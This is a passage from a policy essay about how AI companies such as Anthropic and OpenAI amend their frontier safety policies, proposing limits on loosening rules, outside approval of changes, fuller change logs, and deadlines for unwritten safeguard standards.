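A ban on loosening any rule while a model is under review would stop companies from loosening rules just before a release. But large developers almost always have a model under review. If a company starts a new model every two months and each takes four months to train and assess, it could never loosen a rule. It would be better to judge each model by the rules in force when its training began. The company could then correct a bad rule at any time, but the change would apply only to models it hadn't started training. The drawback is that staff would sometimes have to apply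 two versions of the policy at once.

Either limit requires somebody to decide whether an amendment loosens the policy. This is easy to see when a number goes up, but much harder when a company rewrites a definition. The company could apply the old and new versions to its last five models and publish the results. If any model would face weaker requirements under the new version, the amendment would count as loosening the policy. This test would miss a change that affects only future abilities, so an outside body should be able to overrule the result.

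The same body could approve looser rules in urgent cases. Anthropic would need to give its Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to approve such changes, because the Trust now has only a right to be consulted. The trustees already approve the choice of outside reviewers, and could ask one for advice. OpenAI could state that its Safety and Security Committee must approve any change to the Preparedness Framework. Cautious outsiders might keep a bad rule because nobody would blame them for it. To reduce that risk, a change could go ahead unless they refuse it within 30 days.

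Outside consent would be especially useful for the clauses about competitors. A company that wants to relax its safeguards has to judge how careless its competitor is, usually without inside knowledge, and has a strong interest in finding it careless. An outside evaluator who had worked in both companies would be a much better judge, if both allowed the evaluator to use what he or she had learned there.

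The easiest remedy is to publish the reasons for each change, and both companies already keep a change log. California also requires large developers to justify material changes to their legal frameworks within 30 days. But the logs have gaps. For example, Williams and Freund found no explanation in version 3.0 for why Anthropic had removed its references to cyber operations, in a year when hacking became one of the main worries about AI. A company should also disclose which of its current or planned models an amendment affects. Readers would have looked at the footnote much more closely if Anthropic's note of May 2025 had said that the change would apply to Opus 4 the following week.

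None of these limits would have helped with OpenAI's missing rules for Critical models, because a company can't loosen a standard it hasn't written. OpenAI needs a deadline for writing those rules instead. For example, it could refuse to start any training run with more than a 5% chance of reaching a threshold whose safeguards it has not published. If the first version of the rules turned out to be poor, OpenAI could correct it under the same limits as any other rule.
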